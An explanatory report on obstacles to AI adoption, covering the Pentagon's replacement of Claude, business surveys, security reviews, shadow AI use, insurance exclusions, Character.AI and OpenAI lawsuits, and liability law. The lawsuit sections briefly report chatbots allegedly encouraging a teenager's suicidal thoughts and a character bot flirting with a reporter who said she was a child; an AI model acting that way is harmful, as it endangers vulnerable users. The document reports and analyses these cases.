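The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contract did so largely by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance within days. In May, about nine weeks after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Google and Microsoft.

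The military's use of AI also kept growing. Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's main chatbot platform, which offers models from Anthropic's competitors, had almost 1.7 million users. But that figure is weak evidence of how well the military replaced Claude. GenAI.mil started with Gemini in December 2025 and serves mostly unclassified office work, so most of its users did not lose access to Claude.

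Replacing Claude inside classified systems probably took longer than signing new contracts. Engineers had to connect another model, adjust the instructions they had written for Claude and test the results again. The six-month phase-out suggests that the government expected this to be difficult, although a deadline doesn't show how long the work took. A team that kept Claude until its replacement worked lost only the time its engineers spent on the change and any difference in quality between the two models. The Pentagon has not published when individual systems switched, so outsiders can't tell how many teams were left without a working model in between.

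The ban therefore seems to have changed the military's suppliers more than it slowed the military's use of AI. It also created extra work for contractors, because firms that used Claude throughout their business had to keep it out of their Pentagon projects. The Pentagon had signed similar contracts with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July. A smaller agency with one supplier and few engineers might have coped much worse.

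Civilian agencies went back to buying Claude, although the Pentagon considered Anthropic a security risk. GSA had removed Anthropic from its catalogue in February, but by autumn it was negotiating the 40% discount, and the Department of Health and Human Services chose Anthropic for a contract without competition.

If Anthropic wins in court, contractors could use Claude on Pentagon projects again, unless the department found another way to exclude it. The Pentagon would not have to buy anything from Anthropic. Even then, the military is unlikely to return to Claude as long as Anthropic insists on its two limits and the department insists on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

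## AI agents and assistants inside ordinary companies

An ordinary company can buy an AI assistant without a hospital's hazard log, a bank's model validation or a federal security authorisation, but most companies still do not use AI. Among EU businesses with at least ten employees, 20% used it in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In the United States, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because only the American survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees.

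Surveys of senior executives produce much higher figures. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, cites one in which about 78% of US firms and 71% of UK firms reported using AI. Part of the difference comes from who answers and how the question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, TechInformed reported. The official surveys are better evidence for the economy as a whole because they cover many more small firms.

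### Companies that see no use for AI

Eurostat asks businesses that have considered AI but do not use it for their reasons, and they can give several. The AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article by an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, compares the answers for two years:

| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
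| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Worries about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI is not useful for the business | 20.7% | 17.8% |

Few of the businesses that gave these answers seem to find AI useless, but they made up only 11.1% of those covered by the survey. Another 69% or so neither used AI nor had ever considered it, and Eurostat does not ask them why. A company that sees no use for AI is unlikely to consider it, so the table probably leaves out most such companies.

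The Census Bureau asks businesses that neither use AI nor plan to within six months why they don't, and their answers look very different. The Independent Tribune, citing what appears to be the same survey, reported that about 63% of North Carolina businesses without such plans said AI was not applicable to their operations. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next. JBizNews reported that nearly 82% of American firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable", though it presumably counted only firms without plans to use it. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* similarly found that companies most often cited a lack of identified need and limited skills.

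The American survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, but most don't respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for the months when the Bureau added detailed questions on AI, which left about 117,000 businesses. The survey is mainly about general business conditions, so interest in AI probably had little effect on who responded.

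"Not applicable" can mean that the owner of a roofing firm looked for a use for AI and found none, or that the owner has never tried a chatbot. Either way, the firm would not start using AI sooner if legal review were shorter or if OpenAI released a model earlier, unless that model did something the owner already wanted.

Among companies that considered AI, missing skills are a more common obstacle than legal or privacy worries. But the percentages add up to far more than 100, so many companies must have given two or three reasons, and it is hard to tell which one is holding them back. A firm that hired someone who understood AI might find that this person could also answer most of its data protection questions. Clearer law would do less to solve the skills problem, since the firm would still have no one to set up the system.

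Legal and privacy worries matter relatively more in large companies. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives Eurostat's results as shares of all companies of a given size, including those that use AI, which makes every figure look small. Of companies with more than 250 employees, 10.3% cited missing expertise, 9.3% data protection and 8.1% unclear legal consequences. In companies with 50 to 249 employees, the gap between expertise and the other two was wider, at 10.5% against 8.0% and 7.5%. Large companies usually hold more personal data and employ more lawyers, which could explain the difference.

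A small firm that does not know the rules might postpone a harmless use of AI because it expects them to be much stricter than they are. In guidance updated in November 2025, the European Commission said that a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about specific risks, such as invented facts. According to the AI Council at BCCI, the EU's AI Act does not include this duty among those that carry fines of up to €15 million.

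Only about 3.4% each of medium-sized and large European companies cited ethical objections. The UK government found that businesses reported ethical concerns less often than a lack of need or skills, but considered the ethical concerns more significant.

### Security and compliance reviews

Companies often blame their own reviews for delays in AI projects. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports that 82.9% of 152 IT and security leaders agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed moving AI projects into production. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted the survey in April 2026 and prepared the paper for Protegrity, a data-security vendor, which published it.

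Of the 126 respondents who reported delays, a third said they lasted days or weeks, 37.3% one to three months, 22.2% four to six months, and 7.2% longer. Two-thirds of them, or 55% of everyone surveyed, had delays of a month or longer. The median answer, one to three months, is similar to Anthropic's nine-week delay to the general release of a Mythos-class model, but a company's review delays only that company.

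Each respondent gave one answer for all of a company's projects, so a company where one project out of twenty waited four months might have answered the same way as one where all twenty did. The survey therefore cannot establish Steffen's claim that AI projects face "a 66.7% probability of month-plus delays". It also did not measure costs, so it does not support his conclusion that these delays cost companies more than computing power or talent does.

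Reviews also changed what companies deployed. Because of security concerns, 81.6% of respondents said that they deployed AI agents in a "diminished" state either frequently (42.8%) or occasionally (38.8%). For example, an agent might be able to read a customer database but not change it, or need a person's approval for every action. The question may have made restrictions look more universal than they are, because the closest answer for a company that had deployed agents without ever restricting one was "rarely".

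Many of these restrictions were probably sensible, although Steffen treats them as lost capability. The most common worry, shared by 62.5% of respondents, was that an agent would leak data. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it is hard to fault a company with a much smaller security team than OpenAI's for limiting what its agents can access.

Only two of the 152 respondents (1.3%) described their AI initiatives as paused because of risk or compliance concerns, while more than a third were scaling AI across several departments. This suggests that reviews delay and restrict AI projects far more often than they end them.

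Protegrity sells data protection products, so it benefits if companies see reviews as their main obstacle. When asked how valuable they would find a solution that provides "AI-ready data ...", 91.5% of respondents chose "very" or "extremely" valuable. The results may also be biased because the respondents were security leaders, who know how long a review takes but may not know that a sales team lost interest in the tool during the wait.

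A bigger problem is that the survey's list of seven possible bottlenecks, which included security reviews, audit requirements and slow access to data, omitted poor AI performance. Even so, about 47% of respondents named infrastructure costs and limits on computing power, not far behind the 55% who named security reviews. The survey is decent evidence that reviews commonly delay projects by weeks or months, but weak evidence that they are the most important bottleneck.

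Steffen also warns that a system may be obsolete after a four-month delay, but a company loses less than this suggests if it can change the underlying model, as JPMorgan can with its assistant.

### Agents that engineers cannot check

Engineers who build with AI describe problems that EMA's list left out. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies routinely used only assistants that help write, debug or explain code. Four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. At four of the 12, engineers had tried more advanced systems that the company did not use routinely.

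The interviews revealed four recurring barriers:

- Agents lack context. A company's code, requirements and documentation are often in separate systems, and there is more of it than an agent can use at once.
- Models perform worse on proprietary material, such as a company's own programming language, because they saw little of it in training.
- Agents can respond differently to the same request, and tests cannot fully establish that the result is what the engineers intended.
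- Confidentiality rules can prevent data from leaving the company. Some companies therefore run smaller models on their own machines, which are less capable than the large ones in the cloud.

One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke down the ways a product could malfunction, judged how severe each would be, and produced a table of safety requirements. A person evaluated only the final result, to avoid biasing the earlier steps. The system worked as an experiment, but safety-related use required documented limits on a tool's behavior, which the engineers could not provide because the system's output varied. One participant explained that people in safety-related fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it in daily work.

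The same company had trouble giving its AI the right information. A standard search system could answer direct questions from well-organised documents, but not questions that combined requirements, architecture, regulation and code. A more elaborate system did better, but its engineers had to define in advance what it should cover for each purpose, and the cloud version could search only what the company had stored in the cloud.

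A model that could take in more material and handle unfamiliar programming languages would help with the first two barriers, so a lab's delay in releasing one could matter to these companies. It would do little about the need for documented limits on behaviour. A company that has to run models on its own machines would gain nothing from an earlier release of GPT-6 Astra, but it might gain a lot from a better open-weight model.

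Human review also limits how fast these companies can expand their use of agents. All four companies that gave agents limited tasks required a person to verify the results, and one safety-regulated company required two people to review code. As agents produce more code, reviewers have more to read. Two participants said that for some complex or niche tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking and debugging the AI's code.

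Agents were already useful where engineers could check their work. At a company with its own programming languages and hardware, agents that reviewed code reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. The company kept wider automation out of routine work. It also needed continued access to old versions of its models to reproduce earlier results. A company that depends on an outside supplier has to negotiate this access in its contract, which could be harder if the lab retires old models quickly.

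The study is too small to show how common these barriers are. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and at four of the large companies they spoke to only one person. They also relied on what participants told them instead of observing the work. The Eurostat answers about missing expertise suggest that less experienced companies might have more basic problems.

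### Why companies abandon AI projects

A company can also give up on an AI system, before or after it goes into use. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied the reasons using two sets of cases, 91 from a public database of AI incidents and 17 from a survey of people who develop or manage AI. They sorted the reasons into six groups, and most cases had more than one:

| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Survey cases (17) |
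|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from people affected, staff or the public | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems during development | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational problems | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or skills | 4 | 9 |

Some incident counts in the paper's text differ from those in its summary table, and the table above gives both. The difference is large only for organisational problems, and with either count the main contrast is still that ethical concerns dominate the public incidents while development problems dominate the survey.

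The two sets differ mainly because of how cases get into them. The incident database collects public reports of harm and controversy. A system usually has to be in use before it can harm anyone or attract a journalist's attention, and 85% of the 91 systems were already deployed when their owners abandoned them. A project that fails without publicity because the team lacks data will almost never appear there. The survey could include such projects because it reached practitioners directly, through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops.

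In five of the 17 survey cases, the organisation continued a project that the respondent thought it should have abandoned. Development problems contributed to 11 of the other 12 cases and ethical concerns to three, so development problems were still the more common factor. But the 17 cases came from only 28 practitioners, and people may find it easier to report that they lacked good data than that their project was unethical. The survey shows that ordinary development problems can end projects, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

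Problems often began early in development. One team wanted to identify high-risk labour operations but struggled to get reliable records of which vessels had offended. Another respondent's team realised only when evaluating its model that a colleague's preferred method was not scientifically rigorous. Releasing a better language model earlier would not have given the first team reliable records or the second team a sounder method.

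Abandoning a project does not always delay the use of AI. In three survey cases, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to get the system from someone else than to build it, so its staff may have received a working tool sooner. Many respondents also expected their organisations to return to a project if they had more time, staff or the right partners.

Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. In one of the five cases that continued, the respondent had warned that the AI might invent facts, but the client still wanted a solution with AI in it. At the companies where EMA's respondents worked, a security or technology chief usually approved AI before production, but such a review may come after the company has worked for months on an unsuitable project.

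### Staff who use AI without approval

A slow review does not always stop employees from using AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers, at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. These organisations face strict security rules and introduce AI cautiously, yet participants at 26 of them said staff used unapproved AI tools. The remaining organisation said it had blocked such tools early and had seen no unapproved use.

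Employees mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations or get help with code. Participants attributed this to productivity pressure, easy access and slow approval. One said an organisation that plans in five-year cycles is "not nimble enough" to take advantage of an emerging technology. Some organisations tolerated unapproved tools while staff waited for an official one.

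Official tools reduced employees' use of unapproved AI but did not end it. Many organisations had introduced Microsoft Copilot, but some employees still preferred ChatGPT or Claude, partly out of habit, because they had often started before there was a policy. Suppliers also switched on AI features in software that organisations had already approved, so employees could use unreviewed AI without installing anything.

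The interviews do not show how much time employees spent on these tools. One participant estimated that close to 80% or 90% of people used them, but managers can only guess at use on personal phones. Organisations that monitor their networks have firmer evidence. At one, data-leak prevention software recorded more than 1,300 events in a month, though an event is not necessarily a serious leak.

Larger surveys also suggest that workers' use of AI runs ahead of their employers'. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al.) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. It found that workers sometimes use AI that their firm has not formally adopted, although that does not mean the firm has forbidden it. Many small firms probably have no rules about AI. In a Bank of Canada (2026) survey of 314 business leaders, 70% used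 AI in a typical working week, but more than half of the firms either used it infrequently or did not use it and had no plans to within a year.

If an employee drafts reports with a public chatbot while the company spends six months approving its own, the company's adoption is delayed by six months, but the employee loses much less than six months of use. The employee may miss some benefits, such as answers drawn from the company's own documents, and the company loses oversight of its data for the whole period. Australian participants reported that staff had put engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and material containing personal information into public tools. They said the consequences had been limited so far.

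Unapproved use also makes a lab's release decisions more important, because employees with personal accounts can try a new model the day it comes out, without waiting for their employer's approval. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, these employees would have lost access immediately, while colleagues waiting for an approved version would not have noticed.

None of the Australian participants knew of any unapproved agents in their organisations. They described employees typing questions into a chat window and reading the answers, although a few employees had built their own tools for searching documents. An agent that changes customer records or pays invoices needs access to company systems, which an ordinary employee usually cannot grant. Managers would also have trouble noticing an unapproved agent, so the participants' answers do not prove that there were none. Still, a slow review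 probably delays a company's agents by nearly the full length of the review, and simple chatbot use by much less.

Blocking public chatbots apparently worked at the one organisation that did it thoroughly. Other participants doubted that it would work for them, because staff could switch to personal devices, where the company cannot see what they share. Many organisations preferred to offer an approved tool and monitor the use of others. If they are right, reviewing ordinary assistants faster would improve security as well as speed up adoption.

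### The influence of responsible-AI teams

Some companies employ people to check whether AI is fair, transparent and safe for those it affects, work they often call responsible AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of this work published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, this work usually depended on a few motivated employees who improvised. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, written policies, internal audits and oversight committees. Some leading companies now apply responsible-AI criteria when they buy systems as well as when they build them.

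Responsible AI teams have gained less power than the new jobs and committees suggest. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 find that the people assigned to the work often lack the training to do it well. Some of these people removed sex from a dataset, believing this would make a model fair, although a model can discriminate without that information. Others applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited the task.

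A team like this is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of delay at most companies. In EMA's survey, 47.4% of respondents said the chief information security officer approves AI for production, and 35.5% named the chief information or technology officer. Only 3.9% named a risk or governance committee, and 3.9% the legal, risk or compliance department. Such groups may still advise the person who approves the system, and a security chief who expects them to object might ask for changes first. But when a company says a review delayed its AI, the review was more likely about data security than fairness.

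Responsible-AI teams seem to have more influence when a company fears public criticism. In one early study in the review, organisations told their staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias. This fits the incident database, where ethical concerns contributed to most abandonments, usually after release. A team that found the same problem during development might delay the launch by some weeks but save the company from withdrawing the product later.

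Most of the evidence about responsible-AI teams comes from companies that develop AI. A manufacturer that buys an AI assistant may have no such team and leave this work to its security and legal staff. It also cannot test the supplier's training data for bias or redesign the model, so a responsible-AI specialist there would have the most influence over which supplier the company chooses and which decisions employees may leave to the assistant.

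## Lawsuits, insurance and liability law

Unclear law was among the main reasons European businesses gave Eurostat for deciding against AI. In 2025 and 2026, families and US states sued chatbot companies, and some insurers began to exclude AI from their policies. The clearest effect so far is that companies restricted chatbots for teenagers, who were already using them. It is much harder to find an ordinary business that decided not to use an AI system for fear of a lawsuit.

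### How liability can delay a deployment

A company that worries about being sued might hold an AI system back for any of these reasons:

- It expects to pay more in damages than the system would save, so it waits for a more reliable version or limits what the system may do.
- It wants the supplier to cover its losses, and the two sides' lawyers spend months negotiating an indemnity.
- Its insurer refuses to cover claims involving AI, and the board won't accept the risk without insurance.
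- It can't tell whether a court would blame the supplier, the company or the employee who used the system, so it waits until the law is clearer.

Early cases don't fully settle whether a company that buys an AI tool, its supplier or both must pay when the tool causes harm. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies, on the theory that Workday had acted as those employers' agent.

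### A small chance of a ruinous claim

Suppose a company that makes heating equipment wants an AI agent to answer customers' installation questions. The agent would save $400,000 a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that bad advice leads to an accident and a $20 million claim. The average loss is therefore $200,000 a year, half the savings, so the agent looks worthwhile.

But the company has only $10 million, so the claim would bankrupt it. Over ten years it would save $4 million but face a 9.6% chance of bankruptcy (1 − 0.99¹⁰), a trade many owners would turn down.

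An insurer offers to cover the whole claim for $300,000 a year, which is more than the average loss because the insurer has costs and wants a profit. After paying the premium, the company keeps only $100,000 a year in savings, but the claim can no longer ruin it, so it deploys the agent. An indemnity could have the same effect. If the supplier agrees to pay everything above $1 million, the company's average loss falls to $10,000 a year and it can survive the worst case. If the supplier caps the indemnity at its $100,000 annual fee, the company would still owe $19.9 million. The lawyers therefore have good reason to negotiate the cap, though a six-month negotiation costs the company $200,000 in savings.

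Insurance would not make a more dangerous agent worth deploying. A 3% annual chance of the same claim would mean an average loss of $600,000 a year, and any premium that covered it would exceed the savings. The company would then be right to wait for a safer agent.

The insurer can offer this policy because it has many customers. If it insures 1,000 such companies, it can expect to collect $300 million in premiums a year and pay about ten claims totaling $200 million. But if all the companies use the same model, an update that makes the model give dangerous advice could lead to 1,000 claims at once, totaling $20 billion.

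### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurers gave a similar reason for seeking to limit AI coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI supplier's mistake that causes thousands of losses at once. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusions.

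Verisk, which writes standard forms for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which most businesses hold. It removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version leaves injuries and property damage covered. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, written for policies that protect directors and professional firms, extends to almost any use of AI by anyone.

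There is no well-documented case of one of these exclusions stopping a deployment. Such a case would be easy to miss, because a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a project for lack of insurance. But many companies were already using AI when the exclusions appeared, and some may not have noticed the change at renewal. Others can buy separate cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling policies backed by Lloyd's underwriters in April 2025. For a company that needs such a policy, the exclusion probably adds expense and another review.

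The companies with the largest exposure also kept releasing models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Both can raise billions of dollars, however, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a firm with $10 million would act.

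Lack of insurance has stopped a product in another field. In the summer of 1976, the US government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who would not supply the vaccine without cover. In August, Congress passed a law that let people sue the government instead of the manufacturers, and vaccinations began 50 days after President Ford signed it. The insurers' concern was reasonable, since thousands of people filed claims. The pandemic never came, and the government halted the programme in December after reports of a rare nerve disorder. Lack of insurance would restrict a business that wants an AI assistant less severely, because the business can usually start with a less risky use.

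### What suppliers promise to pay for

AI suppliers have been quick to indemnify customers against copyright claims. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages. Google and OpenAI made similar promises within two months, and Anthropic followed in December. They presumably thought fear of copyright suits was costing them sales, but none has published figures showing that customers signed sooner afterwards.

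These promises have conditions, such as keeping the supplier's filters on. They would not help the heating company, because its problem is an accident. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the supplier can pay. The English hospital trust that lost its X-ray tool when the supplier went bankrupt could not have relied on that supplier to cover a claim.

### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat for minors

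Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented friends. It is the best case for studying how lawsuits affect a deployed AI product, because the suits came early and the company later withdrew its main feature from users under 18.

| Date | Event | Days since the first suit |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer | 0 |
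| 9 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | 48 |
| 21 May 2025 | A judge refuses to dismiss most of Garcia's claims | 211 |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into seven chatbot companies | 324 |
| 16 September 2025 | Parents who have sued testify in the Senate | 329 |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | 372 |
| 25 November 2025 | The ban takes effect | 399 |

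The first suit had an immediate but much smaller effect. On the day Garcia filed it, the company announced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Minors could still have open-ended chats for another 13 months. In the last four weeks before the ban, the company limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit further. After the ban, they could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

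Character.AI attributed its ban on teens at least partly to questions from regulators, according to Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* credits political pressure and news reports, while Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions both lawmakers and lawsuits. The law firm Morrison Foerster suspected that lawyers were behind the ban, because it came "shortly after" a suit over a teenager's death. The timing is weak evidence if the firm meant Garcia's suit, which was a year old by then, but other families had sued in September.

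The timing points more to politics. The ban came 48 days after the FTC opened its inquiry and 16 days after California passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to forbid such chatbots for minors altogether. Press coverage had added to the pressure. Nolan reported that earlier in October journalists had found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

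The lawsuits were still essential because they produced much of this political pressure. Several states began investigating the company after Garcia's suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The parents who testified in the Senate were plaintiffs, and one described how her son had stopped eating and cut himself after months of conversations with the chatbots. Regulators might have taken much longer to act if nobody had sued, and Character.AI might have continued with partial limits until a trial if regulators had ignored the suits. California's law also makes the effects of litigation and regulation hard to separate, because it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

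No court or agency ordered the ban, and no state sued Character.AI until Kentucky did in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The settlements ended the families' cases without a verdict, so other chatbot companies got no final ruling on what the law requires of them.

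The ban restricted a product already in use, so it is not directly comparable to a delay in deployment. Character.AI had 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors in November 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). If each account had belonged to a teenager who would have chatted every week, the ban would have prevented about 110 million user-weeks of use in roughly its first year. The parents who sued would count many of those weeks as harm avoided. Their lawyer, Meetali Jain, welcomed the ban but worried about how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect teenagers who depended on them.

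### Whether the suits bankrupted Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and said it would otherwise shut the platform down. It planned an auction for 1 December.

Legal costs seem not to have been Character.AI's main problem. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration, says that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without the lawsuits. The suits may have hastened its bankruptcy by adding costs and discouraging investors, but the company has not published how much it spent on lawyers and settlements.

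The bankruptcy also shows that a voluntary restriction can easily be undone. The states warned the court that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors. A buyer might do so to gain users, though it would have to expect new lawsuits.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI responded faster to its first suit over a teenager's death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI wrote that day that it would soon introduce parental controls, and it launched them 34 days later, on 29 September.

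The Raines' suit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's parental controls, which the company had promised before the FTC opened its inquiry. But 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the Raines sued, and OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, since five weeks is a short time to build them.

Later changes are harder to attribute to the courts. Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour so it could apply stricter settings to those who seemed under 18. In February it removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in several suits, from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

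OpenAI also postponed a feature that would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman had planned it for December 2025, but the company moved it to early 2026 to get better at recognising minors first. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a release delay that liability might explain, but the suits were at most one reason, because staff and investors also had doubts about the feature and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on its main products.

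Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. By then the company also faced more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The state suits came too late to have caused the changes described above, and they did not stop OpenAI from launching GPT-6.2 Astra to the public five weeks after the October filings.

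The Raines' case could eventually affect release dates more. Their complaint cites the rushed safety tests of GPT-4o in May 2024 as evidence of negligence. If a jury agreed, future plaintiffs could use a lab's decision to cut its tests from months to days as evidence against it. Labs' lawyers might then ask for longer tests before a launch, and liability would become a cause of delay.

### Professionals who fear personal blame

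An employee can fear liability even when the employer has accepted the risk. In Yu and Talwalkar's interviews, one participant said doctors ask who is responsible for a faulty recommendation: the programmer, the company that sold the system, the hospital that bought it or the doctor who made the final decision. Another said doctors with expensive malpractice insurance don't want an algorithm to tell them what to do unless someone else takes over the liability.

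Indemnities don't fully solve this problem. Some suppliers offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but a participant from the legal field pointed out that to the client, the lawyer is still "the sole responsible party" for any mistake. Compensation also can't repair a reputation or restore a professional licence. Judges also worry that a wrong decision based on an AI's advice could be used against them when they run for office.

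Fear of blame does not always keep professionals from using AI. Participants said many lawyers use it to search case files, even though lawyers can face serious consequences if they overlook a document. Doctors rarely used similar tools to search patients' histories, although the tools could save them a lot of work. Yu and Talwalkar attribute the difference partly to doctors' doubts about whether the tools are safe and useful, so liability is only one of several reasons.

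An experiment with mock jurors suggests that doctors' worries are reasonable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A hospital that installs such a tool creates a record of every warning its doctors reject. But once most hospitals use a tool, a patient might also sue a doctor for not using it.

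### An experiment with 1,245 managers

The best causal evidence on how the law affects companies' plans comes from *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), an August 2019 SurveyMonkey survey of US managers in healthcare, transport and retail. The sample was 1,245 responses after excluding people who were not managers, worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees or had not paid attention.

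All the managers read a short text about the spread of AI. A control group then read a paragraph that didn't mention law and said companies need to think about strategy, bias, safety and privacy. The other four groups instead read about a law or regulator. All the managers were then asked how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the following year, from none to ten or more. The average answer was 3.4.

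| What the managers read about | Effect on the number of processes |
|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law on AI | 0.55 fewer, or about 16% |
| The regulator for their own industry | No significant reduction |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | A reduction at least as large as for the proposed law |
| California's new privacy law | A reduction, but significant only after adjusting for many differences between managers |

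The third row is the most relevant to liability. Lee and colleagues reminded these managers that, under existing law, their companies could already be sued for careless use of AI or for discriminatory hiring, and the managers planned to use less AI. The researchers think the managers were unsure how existing law would apply. But the reminder covered several kinds of law, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from fear of damages.

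Managers who read about the proposed general law would also give about three percentage points more of their AI budgets to developing an AI strategy, mainly by spending less on training staff and buying software from suppliers. All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety. A company that acted this way might start using AI later but with a better plan.

These effects are probably larger than the effect of liability on actual adoption. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that it measured intent rather than behaviour. The managers answered within minutes of reading about the law and could easily change their plans later. The survey also predates ChatGPT by three years. It asked how widely managers would use AI, not when, so a 16% reduction in planned uses can't be converted into months of delay.

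### European liability law from December 2026

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely.

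The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A family could sue a chatbot maker under it, but a company whose AI agent paid the wrong invoices could not. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December, so it can't yet have affected many release decisions.

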